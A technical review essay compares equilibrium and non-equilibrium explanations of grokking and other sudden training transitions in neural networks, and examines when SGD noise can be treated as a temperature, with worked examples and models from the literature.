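# Equilibrium and non-equilibrium explanations of sudden transitions in neural network training

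## Training transitions and the meaning of equilibrium

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Each adjustment is meant to lower the loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit a set of training examples. Although the adjustments are small, a network sometimes goes through a training transition, an abrupt change in its behaviour or internal structure after a long stretch in which little seemed to happen. In grokking, the best-studied kind, a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later, meaning that it begins to give right answers on examples outside the training set.

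Physics has a well-developed theory of abrupt change, which grew out of the study of freezing, boiling and magnetism. Researchers have applied it to neural networks in two ways, which do not always describe the same jump. Some treat a training transition as an equilibrium phase transition, in which the state that noisy training would reach if it ran long enough changes suddenly once some quantity, such as the amount of data, passes a threshold. Others treat it as a process in time, in which the network takes a long time to leave one state and reach another.

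### A grokking run

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the phenomenon in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic operations. A later training run from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is a good standard example because the paper also explains what the network had learned.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind language models) on addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 lies between 4 and 6. Training ran for 40,000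 epochs, or passes through the training set.

Training accuracy climbs quickly to 100%, but test accuracy stays low for thousands of epochs, so the network appears only to have memorised the training set. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. The grokking delay is the number of training steps between fitting the training set and generalising. Nanda and colleagues put the end of memorisation near epoch 1,400, so the delay here is roughly eight or nine thousand steps, several times longer than the fitting itself. The data, learning rate and weight decay stayed the same throughout.

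The network was still changing during the flat stretch, however. The finished network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles with trigonometric identities, using five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues removed those frequencies from the outputs at earlier points in training to measure how much the network already relied on them. Its reliance grew between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, while the training and test losses barely moved. The test loss dropped only afterwards, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared. A sudden drop in test loss is therefore weak evidence of an equally sudden change inside the network.

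The gap can be far wider. In the most extreme example from Power and colleagues, division modulo 97 with half the table as training data, training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half caught up only near a million steps. With larger training sets, the two curves tend to rise together. In a task on permutations of five objects, when the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Over a range of dataset sizes, less data delayed generalisation, but final accuracy still reached 100%.

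### The update rules

Write $w$ for the list of all the weights, $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on training example $i$, and $L(w)$ for the average of these losses over all $n$ examples. Full-batch gradient descent with weight decay repeats the step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big[\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\, w_t\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the first term moves the weights downhill, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$. The second term shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\gamma$ at each step. Together, the two terms perform gradient descent on the penalised loss $L(w) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V$, where $V$ is the sum of the squared weights. This penalty is called L2 regularisation.

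Computing the gradient over all the data is expensive, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of $B$ examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\Big[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_t}\nabla \ell_i(w_t) + \gamma\, w_t\Big].$$

The average SGD step over all possible batches equals the full-batch step. Each individual step differs from this average by a random error, which is smaller for larger batches. Because of this noise, two SGD runs from the same starting weights will drift apart, while two full-batch runs will differ only by rounding error. Physical accounts often express the strength of the noise as an effective temperature $T$, usually assumed to be proportional to $\eta/B$, the learning rate divided by the batch size.

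Theorists often work with idealised versions of these rules. Gradient flow is the limit of very small steps, where the weights follow the smooth equation $\dot w = -\nabla L(w) - \gamma w$ with no noise. Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise of a chosen strength to that equation. Experiments often use AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients and applies weight decay separately. The Nanda run used full-batch AdamW, with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$. Once the starting weights and training pairs were fixed, the run had no batch noise, so it is hard to explain with any theory in which such noise triggers grokking.

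### Equilibrium, and why water can stay liquid below freezing

Suppose a noisy training rule runs for a very long time and someone keeps a record of the weights it visits. If the proportion of time in each region settles down, the settled proportions form a stationary distribution. Equilibrium is a stricter condition. It requires that there be no net circulation of probability, and cars on a busy roundabout show how a stationary state can fail it: the number on each stretch stays constant while the traffic keeps going round. At equilibrium the weights follow a Gibbs distribution,

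$$p(w) \propto e^{-E(w)/T}, \qquad E(w) = L(w) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V,$$

so that low penalised loss makes a configuration likely, and a higher temperature weakens the preference.

A region can also hold a lot of probability simply by being large. The free energy of a region $R$ combines its loss and its volume in one score:

$$F(R) = -T \ln \int_R e^{-E(w)/T}\,dw.$$

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. A generalising solution that occupies far more of the weight space can be more probable than a memorising one with slightly lower loss, but the memorising solution can also be the more probable of the two.

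Freezing water shows how a smooth change in conditions can produce a jump. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter sets. The order parameter is a measured quantity that differs between the two states. Here it can be the regularity of the molecular arrangement, which is low in the liquid and high in ice. Near the freezing point, liquid and ice are separate minima of the free energy. The free energy of each varies smoothly with temperature, but the liquid's is lower above the freezing point and the ice's is lower below it. The equilibrium state is the one with the lower free energy, so it jumps from one minimum to the other at the freezing point. Physicists call this a first-order transition.

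The jump is sharp because water contains so many molecules. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) give the general argument in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. For a system with $d$ parts, the probability of an order parameter value $\Phi$ has the approximate form $e^{-d\,\tilde S(\Phi)}$, where $\tilde S$ does not grow with $d$. Suppose two minima of $\tilde S$ differ in height by 0.01. With $d = 10$, the lower one is only about 1.1 times as likely as the other. With $d = 1{,}000$, it is about 22,000 times as likely, and the odds reverse if the difference changes sign. In their networks, the input dimension plays the role of $d$, and in one of their two models $\Phi$ is the overlap between a neuron's weights and those of the true rule. Small systems have only blurred transitions, so Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size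 Transition*, object to calling grokking a phase transition based on steep training curves at a single system size.

None of this gives a time. Pure, undisturbed water can stay liquid well below its freezing point, although ice has the lower free energy. The supercooled liquid is metastable: it is not the best available state, but a barrier holds it in place. To freeze, it must first form a small crystal by chance, a process called nucleation. A crystal of radius $r$ has a surface, which costs free energy, and a bulk, which gains it:

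$$\Delta F(r) = 4\pi r^2 \sigma - \tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3 g,$$

where $\sigma$ is the cost per unit area and $g$ the gain per unit volume. For small $r$ the surface term wins and the crystal tends to melt away. Past $r = 2\sigma/g$ it tends to grow. The barrier at that radius is $16\pi\sigma^3/3g^2$, and the average wait grows exponentially with the barrier divided by the temperature. Further cooling raises $g$ and so lowers the barrier, while a speck of dust can give the crystal a surface to start on. When the water warms up again, the ice melts at the ordinary melting point, above the temperature at which the liquid froze. Between those two temperatures the state of the water depends on its history, which is what physicists mean by hysteresis.

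The analogy is limited because a crystal grows through space, and a network has no comparable space for a droplet to occupy. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, droplets correspond to a fraction of the neurons that have learned a feature of the rule while the others have not. Any barrier lies between regions of weight space.

Metastability matters beyond freezing, including in problems of recovering a hidden signal from noisy data. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) reviews these problems and separates two questions: whether the data contain enough information to recover the signal, and whether an algorithm can do so in reasonable time. It connects the first to the existence of a phase transition and the second to the transition's type, since first-order transitions come with metastable states. Between the thresholds for these two questions, a good answer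 exists but is much harder to find, and sampling methods that reach equilibrium in principle can take time exponential in the size of the system.

### A jump in the final state and a jump in time

To look for an equilibrium transition, researchers train many networks with different values of a control parameter, let each reach its final state, and plot the final states against that parameter. A jump in this plot is an equilibrium transition. A training curve instead follows one network over time, with the control parameters fixed. The Nanda run shows a jump in a training curve, which does not by itself show whether there is an equilibrium transition.

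An equilibrium transition can occur without any matching event during training. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions, where its solutions look like regular polygons. They sampled from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights given the data, which corresponds to the Gibbs distribution here. As the number of examples $n$ rose from 600 to 700, most of the probability moved from pentagons to hexagons, close to the theoretical prediction of about 600. They then trained networks with SGD on 1,000 examples, well above the threshold, and did not observe a pentagon turning into a hexagon. High barriers could be responsible, or the change may be very improbable at each step. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither kind of transition has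 to imply the other, though they conjecture that the transitions seen in training do have Bayesian counterparts.

The converse case needs no noise at all. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a classifier with one weak feature that always reveals the right label and many random features that help only to fit the training set. Let $\theta$ be the contribution of the useful feature and $\varepsilon$ its strength in the input. Under gradient flow, $\theta$ ends at

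$$\theta_* = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon q}\Big),$$

where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the training data and on $\gamma$. As weight decay increases, this end point slides down to zero. The curve has a kink where it gets there, and no jump. Generalisation can still come late. With more examples than random features, the weights on the random features settle quickly, while $\theta$ follows an approximately logistic curve on a time scale of $1/(\varepsilon q)$. A logistic curve that starts near zero stays there for a long time and then rises steeply. The result looks like grokking, with no second minimum to exchange rank with.

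The two kinds of jump can also be part of one explanation, as they are for supercooled water. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small linear network with L2 regularisation, for which theory predicts first-order transitions as $\gamma$ varies. From random starting weights, the network reached the best state in about 10 epochs. With the same settings, but starting from weights that had settled in a poorer state under stronger regularisation, it took about 5,500 epochs and then changed abruptly. The equilibrium transition explains why the poorer state exists and why it is no longer the best one, while the length of the wait depends on how the network escapes from it. But an ordinary grokking run starts from random weights and keeps its settings fixed, so the supercooling explanation applies only if early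 training itself brings the network into the poorer state, which did not happen from the random start in this comparison.

The two readings are easy to confuse. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the theory of Rubin and colleagues as one in which the minima exchange stability when regularisation or training time increases. But training time is not a control parameter in that theory, which concerns networks already at equilibrium and varies the sample size, the noise or the width. The mistake is understandable, because Rubin and colleagues themselves remark that networks often behave similarly as a function of time and of dataset size. When a network sees each example only once, more steps do mean more data. In a grokking run, however, the network sees the same examples repeatedly, so the sample size $n$ stays fixed.

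Experiments can also blur the distinction. If the delay grows steeply as the dataset shrinks, and every run stops after the same number of steps, runs that are merely slow will count as failures. A plot of accuracy against dataset size will show a sharp drop, part of which may shift toward smaller datasets when the runs continue for longer.

The explanations in terms of time are also compatible with one another. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) treats departure from the memorising state as a single problem with two regimes. When the barrier is high compared with the noise, the network leaves only after a rare fluctuation large enough to cross it. Weight decay tilts the landscape, and if the tilt is strong enough to remove the barrier, the weights leave the state without one.

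Five views recur in the literature. Rubin and colleagues treat grokking as an equilibrium first-order transition, in which weights that encode the rule become part of the favoured state once data, noise or width passes a threshold. Ersoy and Wiesner treat it as activated escape, in which the network sits in a metastable state until a rare run of noise carries it over a barrier. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare memorisation to the rapid cooling of a liquid into a glass, and grokking to the glass's slow relaxation, with no entropy barrier in the way. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, attribute the delay to a deterministic drift, as weight decay slowly moves the network through solutions that fit the training data towards ones with smaller weights. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023),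 in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, locate the change in the network's internal features, which stay nearly fixed while it first fits the data and adapt to the task only later. These last two explanations can describe the same run, and Boursier and colleagues present their slow phase as a passage from the lazy solution to the rich one. However, Kumar and colleagues also obtained grokking without weight decay, while the weights grew.

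## Does SGD noise act as a temperature?

The equilibrium and escape views both depend on a temperature. It determines how much a region's volume can compensate for a higher loss in the equilibrium view, and how long a network stays behind a barrier in the escape view. A training run has no explicit temperature, only a learning rate, a batch size and random errors in the gradient. Near the bottom of a single valley in the loss, those errors behave like thermal noise, and a short calculation gives the temperature. Problems arise when theorists apply this result outside that valley or to a network that has already fitted its training data.

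### One weight in one valley

Take a single weight $w$ and a loss $L(w) = \tfrac12 h w^2$, where the curvature $h$ measures how steeply the sides of the valley rise. Let $c$ be the variance of the gradient from one training example to the next. A batch averages $B$ such gradients, so its error $\xi_t$ has variance $c/B$, and an SGD step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(h w_t + \xi_t).$$

The slope pulls the weight towards zero, shrinking it by a factor $1-\eta h$, and the error knocks it away again. The spread stops changing when the two effects balance. If $v$ is the variance of the weight at that point, then

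$$v = (1-\eta h)^2 v + \frac{\eta^2 c}{B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{\eta c}{Bh(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta c}{2Bh}$$

when $\eta h$ is small. A Gibbs distribution in the same valley, $p(w)\propto e^{-hw^2/2T}$, is a bell curve with variance $T/h$. The two variances agree if

$$T = \frac{\eta c}{2B}.$$

The temperature does not depend on the curvature, which is right, because a temperature should describe the noise and not the valley. With $\eta = 0.1$, $B = 32$ and $c = 1$, the temperature is about 0.0016. If $h = 1$, the weight typically sits about 0.04 from the minimum, and the exact formula gives a variance only 5% higher than the approximate one. The average loss exceeds its minimum by $T/2$, or 0.0008, however steep the valley is. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles the temperature.

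Physical accounts often shorten this to "$T$ is proportional to $\eta/B$", which is true only while $c$ stays the same. Much of the difficulty in treating SGD noise as a temperature comes from $c$.

### The Langevin picture

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the corresponding result for many weights. They approximated SGD with a continuous equation that resembles Langevin dynamics, assuming that the gradient errors are Gaussian, their covariance is constant across the region the weights explore, the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and the loss is quadratic in that region. In a linear regression on wine quality data, the predicted spread closely matched the measured spread.

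Mandt and colleagues wanted to use SGD to sample from the Bayesian posterior with little computation. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the data, with the prior included, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-nL}$, which is a Gibbs distribution with $T = 1/n$. For one weight, SGD reaches that temperature when $\eta = 2B/(nc)$. With 3,830 examples, as in the modular addition run, the posterior temperature is about 0.00026, and SGD with $B=32$ and $c=1$ would need a learning rate of about 0.017. Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one. In their theory, adding 90% of the previous step raises the temperature tenfold but leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged.

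The assumptions limit the result to the neighbourhood of one minimum, and Mandt and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions often fail while the weights are still approaching it. A theory of grokking has to compare different regions of the landscape or follow the weights between them. Langevin dynamics can be used for both, because its stationary distribution is the Gibbs distribution however many minima the landscape has. SGD can be treated the same way only if its noise resembles Langevin noise along the weights' whole path.

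### Several temperatures at once

With many weights, $c$ becomes a matrix $C$. Its diagonal entries are the gradient variances of the individual weights, and its other entries measure how the gradient errors of two weights vary together. Langevin noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between directions, but minibatch noise may not be. If two weights have independent errors with variances of 1 and 0.01, their temperatures at the settings above are 0.0016 and 0.000016. The noise in deep networks is much more uneven than this. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) found that the rank of the noise covariance can be as low as 1% of its dimension, so the noise pushes directly in only a small share of the possible directions.

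Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* that the noise covariance is partly aligned with the curvature of the loss, so the noise tends to be stronger in directions of higher curvature. If the alignment were perfect and the noise variance in each direction were proportional to $h$, the stationary variance $\eta c/(2Bh)$ would be the same in every direction. SGD would then spread equally far along all directions, whereas a Gibbs distribution would spread ten times as far along a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. This is awkward for explanations based on free energy, which favour broad regions for their volume, because noise of this kind explores much less of that volume than Langevin noise would.

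The weights can still reach equilibrium when the temperature differs between directions. If the noise is independent along the same axes as the curvature, the weights follow a Gibbs distribution for a reshaped landscape, in which each direction's share of the loss has its own temperature. If the noise and curvature have different axes, the weights do not reach equilibrium.

A two-weight example shows how. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 w_1^2 + \tfrac32 w_2^2$, so the curvatures are 1 and 3. Let both gradient errors have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, so that a batch that pushes one weight up usually pushes up the other. Write $T_0 = \eta/(2B)$. The covariance equation of Mandt and colleagues then gives the stationary covariance of the weights as

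$$\Sigma = T_0\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two variances are exactly those of a Gibbs distribution at temperature $T_0$, so measuring each weight separately would give a single temperature and reveal no problem. But the weights have a correlation of 0.69, while a Gibbs distribution would leave them uncorrelated because the loss contains no term linking them.

The mismatch comes with a steady flow of probability around the minimum. For errors of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, its strength is proportional to

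$$T_0\,\rho\,\frac{h_2-h_1}{h_1+h_2},$$

so it disappears if the errors are uncorrelated or the two curvatures are equal. At $\eta = 0.01$, the average drift in this example would complete a circuit in roughly 650 steps. The weights lose track of their position within about 100 steps, so a plot of the path would look like ordinary jitter. Only a long record would reveal more movement one way round than the other. This is the roundabout of the previous section: the distribution is stationary, but the state is not an equilibrium.

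Chaudhari and Soatto prove more generally that SGD settles into a distribution of the form $e^{-\Phi/T}$, but that $\Phi$ is the loss only if the noise is isotropic. They also argue that the most likely paths of SGD in deep networks resemble closed loops rather than random motion around a point. Wu and colleagues consider the assumptions behind this theory unrealistic, in particular a condition on the force that drives the loops. They also consider it unrealistic to assume, as Mandt and colleagues do, that the noise covariance is constant. The two-weight example assumes constant noise too, but its circulation follows by direct calculation, without any extra condition on the force.

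### Noise that fades as the loss falls

The assumption of constant noise does the most damage in the case of grokking. Wu and colleagues write out the exact covariance of minibatch noise. For batches drawn with replacement it is $C(w)/B$, with

$$C(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\ell_i(w)\,\nabla\ell_i(w)^{\mathsf T} - \nabla L(w)\,\nabla L(w)^{\mathsf T}.$$

For a single weight, this is the average of the examples' squared gradients minus the square of their average gradient. If the network fits every example perfectly, every $\nabla\ell_i$ is zero, so the noise and the temperature are zero too.

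Suppose a model with one weight is trained on two examples in batches of one. In the first case, both examples have their minimum at $w=0$, with curvatures 1 and 3. At $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the weight by 0.9 or 0.7, depending on the example drawn. After 100 steps the weight has typically shrunk by a factor of about ten billion, and it keeps shrinking. In the second case, the curvatures are the same but the minima are at $+1$ and $-1$. No weight minimizes the loss on both examples, so each step pulls the weight towards one minimum or the other and it never settles. The noise has a lasting temperature only in the second case, even though $\eta/B$ and the curvature of the average loss are the same in both.

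A network that has memorised its training set is close to the first case. How far its temperature falls depends on the loss function. With squared error, cutting every error tenfold cuts both the loss and the noise variance a hundredfold. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, if the network gives the right answer probability $1-\delta$, the example has a loss of about $\delta$ and a squared gradient proportional to $\delta^2$. At 99.9% confidence, the noise variance is of the order of a millionth of its early value, if nothing else changes. Weight decay keeps the noise from vanishing, because at the minimum of the penalised loss the gradient of the data loss must still balance the gradient of the decay term.

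A temperature depends on the absolute size of the noise, so it can fall while the noise grows relative to the gradient. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) reports a well-known measurement of this relative noise, the variance of the gradient divided by its squared length, and found that it grows as the loss falls across eight tasks, from image recognition to game playing. This seems to conflict with a falling temperature, but the ratio can rise while the variance shrinks, as long as the squared length shrinks faster.

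Noise that varies with position also has an effect that no temperature can reproduce. Suppose the loss is flat across a region, but the noise variance is twice as large in the right half as in the left. The weights leave the right half faster, so over a long run they spend twice as much time in the left. Under a Gibbs distribution they would spend equal time in each half, because the loss is the same. A network can therefore stay near a memorising solution for a long time partly because the noise is weak there, whatever the solution's free energy.

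Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, worked out what happens once training reaches zero loss. In a large network, the zero-loss solutions form a connected surface, and noise could push the weights along it towards better solutions. When the step size $\eta$ is small, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, does this fairly quickly. Label noise, which randomly alters the training labels, does it on a time scale longer by a factor of $1/\eta$. Minibatch noise produces no movement on either time scale. If a network memorises its training data perfectly and then improves, minibatch noise is therefore an unlikely cause in this limit, and the cause is probably something else, such as weight decay.

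### Adaptive optimisers and full batches

AdamW rescales the noise along with the gradient, so its temperature differs from that of plain SGD. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes both kinds of optimiser as one rule in which a preconditioner matrix $P_t$ multiplies the gradient. $P_t$ leaves the gradient unchanged in plain SGD, while in Adam it divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size.

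The effect on the temperature is easy to estimate when noise dominates the gradient. The typical size of a batch gradient is then $\sqrt{c/B}$. Dividing by it turns $\eta c/(2B)$ into

$$T \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{c}{B}}.$$

Quadrupling the batch size halves the temperature under Adam but quarters it under SGD. Directions whose noise variances differ by a factor of 100 have temperatures that differ by a factor of 10. As the training loss approaches zero, Adam enlarges its steps to compensate for the smaller gradients, so a millionfold drop in $c$ lowers the temperature only a thousandfold. A memorising network is therefore less cold under Adam than under SGD, but $\eta/B$ is the wrong quantity to plot results against when experimenters vary the batch size under Adam.

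AdamW also changes where the weights settle, because it rescales the gradient but not the weight decay. They come to rest where the rescaled gradient balances the decay. In general that is not a minimum of the penalised loss $L + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V$, so a Gibbs distribution built on that loss has the wrong energy as well as an uncertain temperature. Some preconditioners do help. Mandt and colleagues show that, under their four assumptions, SGD samples from the exact posterior if the gradient is multiplied by the inverse of the full noise covariance, suitably scaled. Adam does not achieve this, because it treats each weight separately and uses a square root.

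Full-batch training has no SGD noise. McCandlish and colleagues point out that when a batch contains no repeated examples, the variance of its gradient scales as $1/B - 1/n$ instead of $1/B$. The $1/n$ term is negligible for small batches and cancels the noise exactly when $B=n$. Using $\eta/B$ as the temperature of the full-batch modular addition run therefore gives a tiny positive value, although the true temperature is zero.

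### What researchers have measured

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the temperature instead of assuming a formula for it. They trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset, using a small network that could not fit all its training images and a large one that could. They kept the batch size at 128 and trained for 1.6 million steps at each of many learning rates. For each rate they recorded the average training loss $U$ and estimated the entropy $S$, a measure of how widely the weights spread out, from the distances between 1,000 points along the weights' path. They defined the temperature as $dU/dS$, the rise in loss per unit of extra entropy.

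In the small network, this temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. The large network behaved similarly at moderate rates, but at low rates its loss and entropy kept falling together and its temperature decayed towards zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients of individual examples, which can all vanish in the large network but not in the small one. The two toy cases above differ in the same way.

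The measurement supports only a limited claim, because its temperature minimises the free energy $U-TS$ by construction. It tests whether a single, steadily rising function of the learning rate can minimise it, and such a function could exist even if probability were circulating. The experiments also cannot check the dependence on $1/B$, since they used only one batch size, and they leave out Adam and momentum.

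Normalisation layers bring in weight decay. Many networks contain layers that rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant has no effect on the output. In such a network, noise lengthens the vector of weights while decay shortens it. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, calculated where the two balance. If the noise is isotropic and there are $d$ weights, the distribution is exactly Gibbs, with

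$$T = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\gamma c}{2B(d-1)}}, \qquad \gamma V = (d-1)\,T,$$

where $c$ is now the noise variance in each direction for weights of length one. The second equation has the form of the ideal gas law, with weight decay as the pressure and the squared weight norm as the volume. Quadrupling the weight decay doubles the temperature. An experiment that varies only $\gamma$ in such a network therefore varies the noise as well, which makes it hard to credit a change in behaviour to the penalty alone.

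Although real noise is not isotropic, the theory correctly predicted how the entropy of trained networks varies with learning rate and weight decay. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) derives this scaling from an exact rescaling of the training dynamics, which holds whether or not the system is at equilibrium. The agreement on entropy therefore doesn't show whether the stationary state is a Gibbs distribution. The gas law, unlike the entropy scaling, requires further assumptions about the noise and the loss.

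Another way to measure the temperature is to compare a weight's jitter with its response to a push. In the one-weight valley, a small constant push $f$ moves the average weight by $f/h$, so the response per unit of push is $1/h$. The variance is $T/h$, so dividing it by this response gives $T$ without knowing the curvature $h$. Physicists call this relation between variance and response the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, and its failure is a standard sign that a system is out of equilibrium.

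*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) examines the fluctuation-dissipation theorem in linear regression without weight decay. The theorem holds when there are fewer weights than training examples and breaks down when there are more, which is also when the training error reaches zero. The $n$ examples then constrain only $n$ directions among the $d$ weights, so a fraction $(d-n)/d$ of any initial displacement never fades, or half if there are twice as many weights as examples. Because the weights still depend on where they started, they can't reach a unique equilibrium, however long training runs. The result concerns an average over random datasets, so it doesn't directly measure minibatch temperature, and weight decay would eventually remove the dependence on the starting point. But the theorem fails at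 the same point as in the measurements on image classifiers, where the network can fit all its training data.

### Injected noise as a comparison

Langevin training avoids most of these problems by adding the noise deliberately. After each full-batch step, the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $2\eta T$ to every weight, where the experimenter chooses $T$. This noise is equally strong in every direction and doesn't fade when the network memorises. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the weights follow the Gibbs distribution. If the gradient comes from minibatches, their noise adds to the injected noise, and in the one-weight valley the total temperature is $T + \eta c/(2B)$. With $T = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.001$, $B = 32$ and $c = 1$, minibatch noise raises the temperature by less than 0.2%.

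Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, turned these properties into a test. A source of noise counts as a temperature only if it is isotropic, does not depend on the current weights and so produces a Gibbs distribution. In small transformers, Dong tested six ordinary settings and combinations of settings, including learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. All failed, whereas injected noise passes by construction. Minibatch noise was already known to have a covariance that would fail so strict a test, so the measured differences in noise strength are more informative. The strength of SGD noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had acquired the skill and networks still on the plateau before it, and the strength of dropout noise differed by a factor of 72. Even a factor of 2.5 matters, because waiting times depend exponentially on barrier height divided by temperature.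 If a barrier is ten times the temperature, raising the temperature 2.5-fold makes it only four times the temperature and shortens the wait about 400-fold. Dong also found that higher learning rates did not help networks cross barriers, after allowing for the faster pace of training at those rates, which counts against treating the learning rate as a temperature, at least in these networks.

However, replacing minibatch noise with Langevin noise can change how well a network generalises. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which Langevin noise of the same overall strength led to worse generalisation than SGD. In their own work, networks trained with other kinds of random noise generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, provided that the noise had the same covariance. The covariance seems to matter more than whether the noise is exactly Gaussian, and a single temperature doesn't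 capture it. A grokking experiment that uses Langevin training can therefore be a fair test of an equilibrium theory but provide little evidence about ordinary SGD.

For ordinary SGD, the temperature is most reliable near a single minimum, when steps are small, batches are much smaller than the dataset, and the training loss cannot reach zero because the network is too small or the labels conflict. Even then, it describes the weights accurately only if the noise is similar in all the directions that matter. Most grokking runs do not meet these conditions during the period that needs explaining. Experimenters can still use $\eta/B$ more loosely, as a control parameter to set and compare between runs of the same network under SGD, without assuming that the final states follow a Gibbs distribution. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025), for example, uses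 $\eta/B$ as the temperature axis of its phase diagram while describing training as a non-equilibrium process.

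## Grokking as a first-order equilibrium transition

Rubin and colleagues train networks until the weights equilibrate, using Langevin training because it has an exact temperature, which ordinary SGD lacks. They vary the sample size, the noise or the width, and identify grokking with the point where a new kind of neuron, whose weights encode the rule behind the data, appears in the equilibrium distribution.

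### The cubic teacher

In their first model, a known function, the teacher, labels the data and the network has to recover it. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The label depends on the input only through its component along one hidden direction $w^*$, a vector of length one:

$$y = z + \varepsilon\,(z^3 - 3z), \qquad z = w^*\!\cdot x.$$

The linear and cubic parts are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs, so a network can learn one without the other. The network has $N$ hidden neurons,

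$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\mathrm{erf}(w_i\cdot x),$$

where erf is an S-shaped function. Rubin and colleagues set the weight decay so that, without any data, each output weight $a_i$ would have variance $\sigma_a^2/N$ and each entry of $w_i$ variance $\sigma_w^2/d$.

The remaining setting is the noise strength $\sigma^2$. If $L$ is half the mean squared error, the temperature is $T = \sigma^2/n$. Weight decay on its own gives a weight a variance of $T/\gamma$, so lowering $\sigma^2$ while keeping the variances above fixed requires lowering the weight decay in proportion. Changing the noise in this theory therefore changes both the temperature and the weight decay of an ordinary training run.

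The cubic part is hard to learn for a standard infinitely wide network, because its features stay fixed and it doesn't favour a cubic function of $z$ over any other cubic function of the inputs. With $d = 150$ there are about half a million such functions, and the network would need about as many examples. A finite network can learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples. It learns the linear part easily, which moves its neurons towards $w^*$, and this alignment then helps it learn the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues call this assisted learning. They say further work is needed to prove that it changes how the amount of data required grows with $d$.

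### From 100,000 weights to one overlap

A network with 700 neurons and 150 inputs has 105,700 weights. Three approximations reduce their distribution to a function of one number.

In the first approximation, each neuron interacts with the others only through the network's average error. This becomes exact for wide networks with small output weights, where the neurons are independent and identically distributed. The second approximation replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. After that, $n$ and $\sigma^2$ matter only through their ratio, and the average error has two parts, $b\,z + c\,(z^3-3z)$. The coefficients start at $b=1$ and $c=\varepsilon$ when the network has learned nothing, and fall to zero as it learns. The third approximation uses the large input dimension. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to $w^*$ has nearly the same length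 in every neuron, so only the overlap $\Phi = w\cdot w^*$ still matters.

The result has the form that the first section gave for large systems, $p(\Phi)\propto e^{-d\,\tilde S(\Phi)}$, with

$$\tilde S(\Phi) = \frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{D}\left(b - \frac{2c\,\Phi^2}{D}\right)^{\!2}, \qquad D = 1 + 2\sigma_w^2 + 2\Phi^2.$$

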